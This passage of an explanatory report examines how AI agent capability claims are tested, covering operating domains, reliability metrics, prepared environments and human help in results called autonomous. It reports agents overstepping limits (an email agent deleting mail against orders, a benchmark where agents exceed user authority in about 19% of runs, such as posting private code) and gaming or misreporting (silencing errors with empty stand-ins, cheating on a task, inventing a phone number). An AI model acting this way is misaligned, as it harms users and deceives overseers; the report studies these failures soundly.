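At one minute per test, that is almost two years of testing, and an eleventh attribute would raise that to eight years. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) describes the same growth for a domain built from several dimensions, and proposes testing only some of the combinations when there are many.

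One common way to choose the subset is *pairwise testing*. As *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains, the tests must together include every combination of values for every two attributes. Two attributes with four values each have 16 combinations, and a single test can include only one of them, so the tester needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen can be enough for up to five such attributes. Ten attributes need only a few dozen tests, because each test includes one combination for each of the 45 pairs of attributes.

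Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions hold at once. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong sum only when the message is in German, the order had a discount and the customer returned only some of the goods. Ten attributes form 120 groups of three, each with 64 combinations of values, for a total of 7,680 combinations. Thirty tests can cover at most 3,600 of them, so more than half would go untested.

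A single run of each test isn't enough for an agent either. An agent that fails 20% of the time under a certain pair of conditions will pass a single test of that pair 80% of the time. Testers must also divide continuous quantities such as price into a few bands, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes, and the agent may fail at a price that no test uses. Nor can a scheme of this kind include an attribute that nobody has identified.

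### Conditions that change after the test

An agent's surroundings can change while its written domain stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention databases that move to new systems, services that change the format of their replies, and updates to the agent's tools. An update to the model can make an agent less consistent without changing its average accuracy. An agent may also accept as true a fact that another agent invented. A shop can keep its own model and harness at a fixed version, but it can't prevent changes to the courier's website or to the software that a customer uses to write complaints.

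An agent can also meet new conditions when its owner moves it from a test to real work. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an email agent used by Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The agent had behaved well for weeks on her test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting messages anyway. The real inbox was much bigger, and her instruction appears to have been lost when the agent condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. A careful developer might have listed inbox size as a condition, but Yue, a specialist in the field, had not thought of it.

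People who run tests can be wrong about the conditions, too. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which Rabanser and colleagues maintain, reports that agents in their experiments could open a file containing the correct answers until the team found and fixed the flaw. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the instructions in some of its security tests described a simulation without internet access, although the models were connected to real systems.

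### Agents that exceed their authority

A written limit is also of little use if the agent ignores it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user allowed. They turned these into test tasks, then made 242 more by varying the field of work, the harm at stake and the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286.

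Each task has an *authorization contract* with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that go beyond the user's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it exceeds its authority by posting the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

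No technical control blocked the forbidden actions, and the agent could complete every task without taking them. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, which gave 286 × 8 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Another model judged the logs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authority in 97.

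| Runs | Share that exceeded the user's authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best and worst combination of model, effort and harness | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the environment, and ordinary pressures (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

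Among the runs that completed the task, the share was 19.1%, so someone who saw only the finished work would have no sign of the problem. The share also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. It could also be too low for these tasks, since the judge checked only for the actions named in each contract. The last row does not prove that asking the user keeps an agent in bounds, because the agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see.

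The finding is most worrying for limits that exist only as instructions. A payment system can enforce the refund agent's €150 cap, but a shop can't enforce every limit this way. The agent has to write to customers, and a cap on payments won't stop it from promising one of them €300.

### Interrogating and monitoring the model

Ryan and McDermid propose that developers design the system from the human description, then test the trained model to find out where it actually works. Safety engineers would study the gaps between the described domain and the learned one and look for ways to guard against them. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy, because retraining can shift the learned domain and force them to revise the safety analysis. Once the system was in use, a monitor would check whether it had left the learned domain. The monitor's designers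 would have to decide how long a departure they could tolerate.

Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure whether this is feasible. Someone has to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and nobody has an established way to do that. Outsiders would find it harder still because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, customers of commercial models can't normally see the internals.

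### Measuring reliability under variation

Rabanser and colleagues' method works without access to the internals. They repeat a task, vary its conditions and record what changes. Their twelve metrics fall under four dimensions, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it captures | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Five runs of every task |
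| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds when conditions vary | Reworded requests; changed data formats; faults injected into tool calls with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | A language model checks the logs |

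Consistency of outcome has a simple formula. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging it in could obscure a rare disaster.

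Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only its 26 tasks without known errors. Across both benchmarks, they report accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

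The formulas partly explain the contrast between those two ranges. An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for consistency. In the GAIA results in Princeton's *Benchmark*, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. Robustness is also measured relative to each agent's own accuracy, so a weak agent can score well on it. A buyer should therefore read the reliability score alongside accuracy and the separate metrics.

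Those separate metrics support part of Ryan and McDermid's argument. Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but many had more trouble with rewording. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA answered 68.5% of the original questions correctly, but only about 53% when they were reworded, which is 77% of its original accuracy. The rewording didn't change the meaning, so a written domain that specified the language and the type of question would not have distinguished between the two versions.

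On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent in customer service has only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. This is a reason to prefer a narrow domain, which may protect an agent even from variations that the domain's author never considered.

Monitoring looks harder in the same setting. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Wrong charges and refunds were also the most common rule violation. A refund agent's reported doubts would therefore be a poor way to detect its mistakes. A second model could monitor the first, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that it may have the same weaknesses, while fixed rules catch only the failures that someone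 foresaw.

### How supporters of declared domains reply

Evidence can still refute a claim whose list of conditions is incomplete. If the company states that its agent gets at least 95% of requests right under the written conditions, a shop can collect requests that meet them and count the errors. Without the list, the company can dismiss any failure as an unusual case. The test works only if every request that meets the written conditions counts as inside the domain, however odd it is otherwise. If the company could exclude a failure afterwards because the page didn't mention part-returns, nobody could test its claim.

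The company can also avoid testing a million combinations by drawing its test requests at random from a shop's real messages. Strange phrasings, discounts and part-returns then turn up as often as they do in the shop, whether or not anyone has named them. However many attributes there are, 59 correct decisions in a row are enough to support a 95% success rate. Random sampling works much less well for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a serious error happens less than once in 10,000 requests, the company would need about 30,000 requests without one. It would also have to draw a new sample whenever the model or the shop's customers changed.

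Monitoring also needs stated limits. Bensalem and colleagues accept that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures at design time, but they point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't establish whether the agent is within the conditions for which its guarantees hold. A request for a €400 refund may resemble thousands that the model has seen, even though this agent is allowed to pay only €150. The agent may also correctly handle a message in a rare dialect that a monitor would flag as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues' experiment depended on written limits too, since they could count overreach only after stating which actions were out of bounds for each task.

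The sceptics don't reject lists altogether. Ryan and McDermid begin with a human description, and Rabanser and colleagues want researchers to eventually define operating conditions formally while measurement continues in parallel. The two sides differ more over how to treat an agent's failure inside its declared domain. Supporters of declared domains count the failure against the claim, while Ryan and McDermid think it may reveal a condition missing from the list. A developer can act on both views by adding the condition to the next version of the domain and still counting the failure in the old version's published success rate.

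## How much of a result comes from the prepared environment

Even a complete list of conditions doesn't settle whether the agent or the people who prepared it should get credit for a success. Apptronik spent weeks on post-training before its robot reached the Mercedes-Benz line, and the refund agent needs up to four hours of an employee's time before it can apply a shop's policy. Such preparation can be seen as part of the agent, or as human help that makes the agent look more capable than the next customer will find it. How much this distinction matters depends on how much the preparation contributes to the result.

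### An experiment with 432 configurations

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied the setup of a coding agent and measured the effects. They used four scientific tasks: estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, recognising the stretches of DNA where cells start reading a gene, and predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task, the agent's computer held a specialist model published by other scientists. The agent had to find the model, work out how to use it and write the code.

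The researchers changed five things: the information they gave the agent, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly they told it to check its answer, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and the size of the underlying model, for which they used three versions of Qwen3.5. That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. They ran each one five times on every task, for 8,640 runs in all. The information came in four levels, each adding to the one before:

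- *none*: only the task description and the data;
- *identity*: which specialist model suits the task;
- *interface*: how to load that model and call it;
- *protocol*: a full recipe for the task.

Their main measure is the share of a gap that the agent closes. If *B* is the score of the language model answering alone, *R* the score of the specialist model and *S* the agent's score, then

G = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

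An agent that does no better than the language model alone gets 0, and one that matches the specialist gets 1. On the galaxy task the scores are values of R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is what someone would get by giving every galaxy the average redshift. The language model alone scored −2.701, the specialist 0.753 and the agent −0.109 on average, so

G = (−0.109 + 2.701) / (0.753 + 2.701) = 2.592 / 3.454 ≈ 0.75

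The agent closed three-quarters of the gap, and its average result was still slightly worse than giving every galaxy the same number. G is high here because the language model's own guesses were so bad. The raw scores show more clearly what the information did. These are for the 20-minute limit:

| Information | Mean R² | G | Completed runs with R² of 0.25 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.713 | 0.58 | 92% |
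| Identity | −0.516 | 0.63 | 84% |
| Interface | −0.380 | 0.67 | 66% |
| Protocol | 0.753 | 1.00 | 0% |

Most of the improvement came with the recipe, which gave the code for preparing the images and making the final estimate, including the number of similar galaxies to compare. The agent still had to carry out the recipe, but a person had already solved the hard part.

To compare the five settings, Wiedmann and colleagues took the difference in average G between each setting's best and worst levels and divided it by the typical spread among repeated runs. They left out the astronomy questions, where the language model beats the specialist and G has no meaning.

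| Models and setting | DNA | Galaxies | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.5: model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5: time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: information | 0.52 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5: time limit | 1.59 | 1.88 | 1.80 |

For the Qwen models, information mattered more than model size on all three tasks. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because information ranged from nothing to a complete solution, almost the widest range possible, while the models were three sizes from one family. Including a much older model would probably have made the effect of the model look larger. For Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than information, though only narrowly on RNA. Wiedmann and colleagues checked whether this was because it generated text faster and found that it didn't. The contribution of preparation therefore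 has to be measured again for each model.

The effect of preparation also has to be measured over many runs, because about 54% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt was noise between repeats of the same configuration. Preparation can also lower accuracy. On the astronomy questions, the language model alone got 96.7% right, but 99.8% of runs used the weaker specialist. The full recipe for running that specialist lowered the agent's accuracy from about 71% to 62%.

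Telling the agent to check its work made little difference. Without a checking tool, the agent checked only the format of its answer in about three-quarters of runs, whatever the instructions. When the researchers added a tool that scored the current answer against the true one, average G for the middle-sized Qwen model rose from 0.82 to 0.92. These findings are also relevant to the software projects below.

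### What Anthropic's researcher built around the C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns source code in the language C into instructions for a processor. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. The result was 100,000 lines of code that can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the environment around them:

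- a loop that started a new session whenever an agent finished one, with a system of text files through which agents claimed tasks;
- tests, which he assembled from existing compiler test suites and from build scripts he wrote for open-source programs;
- short test reports, so that the output wouldn't fill the model's working memory, and a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours on testing;
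- automatic checks on every change, which he added near the end when new features kept breaking old ones.

The most ingenious part of the environment was a test for the Linux kernel build. The build is one large task, so all 16 agents had hit the same bug, fixed it and overwritten each other's work. Carlini's test used GCC, an established compiler, as a source of correct results. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and each agent could look for a different bug.

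The agents chose what to work on, wrote the code, merged conflicting changes and kept notes on failed approaches. Carlini specified a few features of the design but not how to achieve them. He also shows that his environment wasn't enough by itself. When he gave the same project to earlier Claude 4 models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

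Press accounts differed on how much humans were involved. Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* added "With Zero Human Input" to its headline, which Carlini's own report contradicts. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) was more accurate. Carlini watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests in response, so some of what looks like preparation happened during the two weeks.

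The compiler is incomplete and relies on GCC for some steps. One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs compact 16-bit code, which the agents could not produce, so their compiler calls GCC for it. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The compiled programs were less efficient with every optimisation on than GCC's were with every optimisation off. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code and, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), was generally impressed. Willison also took from the review that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the writing of code.

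### A browser and a port

In January 2026, Cursor, a maker of coding tools, presented a web browser that hundreds of agents had written from scratch in close to a week. Fortune (2026) described the agents as running for the week without any human intervention. But in Cursor's own account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a good deal of work on the harness. In the first design, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. A second design removed the waiting, but the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The design that worked had planners to create tasks, workers to complete them and a judge to decide whether to continue. Lin writes that the harness and models matter, "but the prompts matter more", and that getting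 the prompts right took extensive experimentation.

Lin reports more than a million lines of code but no pass rate on any test suite, and a reader can't tell from a line count how much of the browser works. Browser developers can use public conformance suites, which check whether a browser follows web standards. Willison, in a post that Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces, calls such suites "the cheat code" for a project like this. He also noticed a garbled tab name and unstyled buttons on Google's home page.

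Jarred Sumner had a much stronger check in the existing tests for Bun, Sumner's program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 agents at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, moved Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days for around $165,000. Bun belongs to Anthropic, so this is again a developer's account of its own model. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version unchanged. They make over a million individual checks, and Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms.

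Sumner also prepared carefully. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical Zig code, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Other agents made a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When agents later silenced errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions for the agents reviewing the code. Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

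Even so, a million checks missed 19 known regressions in the new version, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Projects with fewer checks risk missing more.

### The same model in different harnesses

Each of these projects had only one set-up, so they can't show what would have happened with another. ARC-AGI-3, run by the non-profit ARC Prize, gives a cleaner comparison. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. With two settings that keep the reasoning and summarise long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both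 settings in its own products.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores used a standard set-up without provider-specific settings so that comparisons would be fair, as The Decoder reported. It has since adopted both approaches. Under its current rules, ARC Prize may report results from a *Standard* harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and from a *Provider Adapter* harness, which uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. It labels the two separately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for one model:

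| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, but noise is unlikely to explain gaps of 36 to 81 points, all in the same direction. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098 for maximum effort. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, so the games can no longer separate the strongest models.

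Other comparisons find much smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, each in three coding harnesses. The best score from three attempts hardly changed with the harness, and the models kept the same ranking, although their average scores changed somewhat more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one study in which scores for the same model differed by 27.4 percentage points across five harnesses, and another in which five harnesses differed by 4.9. It points out that researchers have seldom checked whether switching harnesses changes a score more than rerunning the same one. In the paper's own repeated tests on hard tasks, no harness led consistently.

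The most likely explanation for the spread is that a harness has a large effect when it leaves out something the model depends on, such as its memory of earlier moves, and a much smaller effect when all the harnesses compared are finished products.

### Preparation that ships and preparation done by hand

OpenAI's argument implies that preparation counts as part of the agent if it ships with the product, but not if someone has to redo it by hand for each task. Customers get the shipped preparation when they buy the agent, so a test without it measures a system they don't use. They have to supply the manual preparation themselves, and may not have anyone as skilled as Carlini to do it.

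| Case | Ships with the product | Already existed | Done by hand for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy task with recipe | Model | Specialist model, catalogue of galaxies | Recipe, working software set-up |
| C compiler | Claude Code | GCC, public test suites | Loop, build scripts, kernel test |
| Browser | Models; later, the harness | Conformance suites | Prompts, harness designs |
| Bun | Claude Code and its workflow feature | Bun's code and tests | Translation guide, trial run, changes to workflows |
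| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Model and memory features | Nothing | Nothing specific to a game |

Under the rule, the higher ARC-AGI-3 score is clearly the agent's own, while the galaxy recipe is clearly help from the prepared environment. The C compiler result also comes mostly from such help. An accurate claim would be that agents can write a compiler once an expert has built a way to test it.

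The browser project shows that the prepared environment's share of a result can change over time. Plushcap's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, a summary of a Cursor announcement, describes agents for paying customers with a harness that grew out of the browser project. At least part of what was special preparation in January therefore became part of the product.

Bun's most valuable support was its tests, which the team had built over years for its own purposes. The rule doesn't cover them, because they were neither shipped nor made for the occasion. The operating domain should list such resources as a condition. Here, the claim holds for programs with a thorough test suite that doesn't depend on the programming language. Many companies have old software without such a suite, and they should not expect a similar result in 11 days.

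Defenders of preparation can also point out that the human effort may be small compared with the work it makes possible. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, compared with three hours of planning and 11 days of close monitoring by one engineer. The time per task also falls when many tasks share the same preparation. If preparation takes time *P* and serves *n* tasks, it adds *P*/*n* to each. The refund agent's four hours come to 24 seconds per request over the first month's 600 requests and two seconds over a year, while Carlini's work served only one compiler.

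The best counterargument is that shipping proves little by itself, since a developer can build the answers to a demonstration into the product. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* includes a copy of the organisation's community table that shows how far this could go. ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", scores 95.3%, marked with an asterisk. OpenClaw, a general agent that ARC Prize adapted to the games, scores 5.2%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* now requires submissions to be general purpose. The rule should likewise count shipped preparation as part of the agent only if it also works on tasks that its makers had not seen.

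### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An experiment could measure how much expert preparation contributes to a result. Researchers would collect new tasks of the kind a product is meant for and run each one under two conditions, first with only what a customer receives, then with an expert free to write instructions and build tests. They would record the expert's hours. If the success rates were close, developers could fairly leave hand preparation out of their headline claims. If the rate fell from 70% to 50% without preparation, the developer should report both rates and the expert's hours. A third condition, in which ordinary customers prepare the environment, would show how much the result depends on the expert.

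The noise makes this expensive. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 70% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 90 runs per condition. At $20,000 per compiler, two conditions would cost $3.6 million. Researchers would have to use smaller tasks and accept some doubt about whether the results carry over to large ones.

Removing one support at a time, which evaluators call ablation, shows what a buyer would lose without that support, and this is what the buyer needs to know. Such an experiment still wouldn't divide the credit into shares. Carlini's project failed with earlier models, and by his account the agents would have solved the wrong problem without good tests. If removing either the newer model or the tests loses the whole result, each is responsible for 100% of it.

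The answer will also go out of date quickly, because agents are taking over some of the preparation. Carlini wrote his own loop and tests in early 2026. A few months later, Claude wrote most of Sumner's translation guide and edited the workflows when he asked. Developers could repeat the experiment with each new model and report how many hours of expert preparation the agent still needs to reach the same success rate.

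## How much human help lies behind results reported as autonomous

People also help while an agent is running, and evaluators disagree about which kinds of help count against a claim of autonomy. Restarting a crashed program seems different from telling the agent how to solve the problem, although either may take only a minute. The iPhone app that an agent published in Apple's App Store is a good case to start with, because Kapoor and colleagues recorded what both the people and the agent did.

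### Five interventions, one of them counted

The evaluators gave the agent a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer programme. The setup took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. They then did two dry runs, without submitting anything to Apple, and fixed the faults they found.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple took ten days to decide. The evaluators had set the agent to check for news every five minutes instead of the usual 30, which helps explain why waiting accounted for nearly all of the $1,000 cost. Partway through, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its notes without being asked, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

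People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues class one intervention as avoidable, the help with the forgotten credentials. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent found a stored key and carried on without signing in. They excuse the other four, which were a restart after the harness crashed, approvals of security prompts that Apple doesn't let software click, and a final approval before release. They don't say which of these three kinds happened twice. They also describe the final approval in one place as Apple's requirement, which would hold up any agent, and in another as their own, which evaluators could drop.

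The headline depends on what counts:

| What counts | Human help |
|---|---|
| Interventions caused by the agent's own shortcomings | 1 |
| All interventions during the run | 5 |
| All interventions and preparation | 5, plus about eight hours of setup and two dry runs |

By the last count, people spent more than ten times as long on setup as the agent spent building and submitting the app. They also checked on the agent every day, and none of the three counts includes that time. But nobody has to repeat the setup for the next app, so over 100 apps it comes to less than five minutes each. If a person must approve every release, though, 100 apps need 100 approvals. An app store worried about spam should therefore care more about the approval, which was excused, than about the intervention that Kapoor and colleagues counted.

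The counted intervention may not have mattered much to the outcome either. The agent used the stored key to resume monitoring, so Apple probably already had the app and would have reached a decision anyway. Without the final approval, the app would not have appeared. Kapoor and colleagues classify interventions by their cause, which suits a test of what the agent can do, but a company deciding how many staff it needs has to classify them by their consequences.

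The agent had asked for help with the credentials, but it invented a telephone number without asking, using one reserved for fiction. Only the logs revealed this, and a count of interventions would have missed it. The evaluators had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. A test that penalises requests for help can make an agent look more autonomous by making it less honest. Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot.

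### The human role in ten other projects

Kapoor and colleagues also label the human role in ten earlier open-world evaluations:

| Human role | Projects |
|---|---|
| Setup only | Claude playing Pokémon; AI Village, where agents with a shared chat pursue goals such as fundraising; Cursor's browser; three office tasks at Epoch AI; a design tool written by OpenAI's Codex |
| Monitoring | Project Vend, a small shop run by Claude; Carlini's C compiler |
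| Collaborative | A rewrite of the web framework Next.js; Andrej Karpathy's automated experiments in training a small language model |
| Mixed | Training a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer |

The labels are too broad to rank the projects by autonomy. "Monitoring" understates what Carlini did, since he wrote new tests in response to the agents' mistakes. Karpathy's project is labeled collaborative, yet his agent had full control over the training settings and ran about 100 experiments overnight.

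The project with the mixed label is the most informative because the researchers tried it with and without human guidance. Working alone, Claude Code and Codex both cheated in their solutions. With guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and its network could also carry out multi-step computations it had not been trained on. Human guidance appears to have decided the outcome, although this was a single task.

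Help is also common in everyday work at an AI company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the coding agents its researchers use. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one intervention. An intervention could be a typed password or a corrected plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much people contributed.

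### Levels and interaction cards in mathematics

Mathematicians have a particular reason to separate human work from the machine's, because whoever finds a proof gets credit for it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for predictions about AI whose blanks include the level of human supervision, the cost and the success rate.

Google DeepMind has proposed a more detailed scheme. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof, checks it and revises it until its own checker approves or it runs out of attempts. They sort results into three levels of autonomy:

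- *H, primarily human*: people produced the core mathematics, and the AI did minor work such as searching the literature;
- *C, collaboration*: people and the AI both made essential contributions;
- *A, essentially autonomous*: the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A separate scale from 0 to 4 rates the result's importance to mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues give their highest combined rating, A2, to a paper on eigenweights, which are constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. The 2 means the result is good enough for a research journal.

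They also publish *interaction cards*, which list in order what people asked and what the AI returned. In each of the three exchanges on the eigenweights card, a person asked about a different family of mathematical groups and Aletheia gave a correct solution. By contrast, the card for a level C paper on networks shows that Aletheia outlined a proof and supplied its main ideas, and the human authors then worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some of the steps.

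A card is more useful than a level because it shows the exchanges, so readers can disagree with the level. A reader could argue, for example, that the person who took Aletheia through the eigenweights one family at a time had already divided up the problem. Feng, Trinh and colleagues also released the prompts and outputs, so an outsider can check.

A card begins with the first question and leaves out how people came to ask it. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider test on research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them. Human authors also wrote the final version of every paper. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) omits these qualifications and says that Aletheia completed the entire research process "entirely independently".

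People also have to find the good answers among the bad ones. DeepMind gave Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, of which mathematicians could grade 200:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

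Only four of the 13 were new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. People therefore had to look through 53 candidates for each new result. All four are at level A because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them. The level doesn't count the work of checking candidates, which is reasonable for assigning credit, since a referee who checks a paper doesn't become its author. But it would be a poor guide for a mathematics department that wanted more such results and had to pay the graders.

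Schemes also differ in how much human help they allow under the word "autonomy". In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, the highest level of autonomy includes regular human review and changes of course. DeepMind would put such a project at level C if the changes were essential.

### What First Proof required and what entrants disclosed

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research whose answers they had never published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. The organisers did not enforce rules on human involvement or grade the solutions. DeepMind and OpenAI gave these accounts of their entries:

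| Entrant | What people did | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Aletheia | Pasted in the questions unchanged; ran the agent twice and reported the better result for each question | 6, one of them disputed |
| An internal OpenAI model | Sometimes suggested retrying a strategy; asked for fuller proofs after feedback from experts; chose the best of several attempts on some questions | 5 |

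Both scores come from Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who work for one of the two competitors. They consulted experts on Aletheia's answers, but for OpenAI's answers they report their understanding of what experts think.

Aletheia's two runs produced four and five correct solutions, so choosing the better answer to each question added one or two. The experts who graded the answers contributed no mathematics to them, but they did supply the knowledge of which answer was right, which the agent didn't have. A mathematician with only the agent would have had to check both answers.

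OpenAI calls its entry a fast sprint and says "our process was not as clean as we would like". The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called the human prompting "rule-breaking", which seems harsh given that the organisers enforced no rules about it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues call the guidance "undisclosed", although OpenAI names the kinds of help it gave. But OpenAI's description refers only to "some attempts" and "some problems", so it doesn't show which proofs depended on the help. Anthropic (2026), another competitor, said that the details of how the problems were solved "matter a lot".

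The organisers removed most of this doubt in the next round by running the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The organisers started each system on a fresh cloud computer and gave it ten new problems and 24 hours, with no further interaction. They restricted incoming connections, kept the logs, and had experts grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

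At least one of the four systems produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. AI systems can therefore solve research problems without anyone helping during the run. Three of the four ran in harnesses that academic teams had built beforehand, so the result still involved human preparation. For a less formal public round, Abouzaid and colleagues asked entrants for a complete transcript, with details of human involvement, and a record of the computing they used.

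### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

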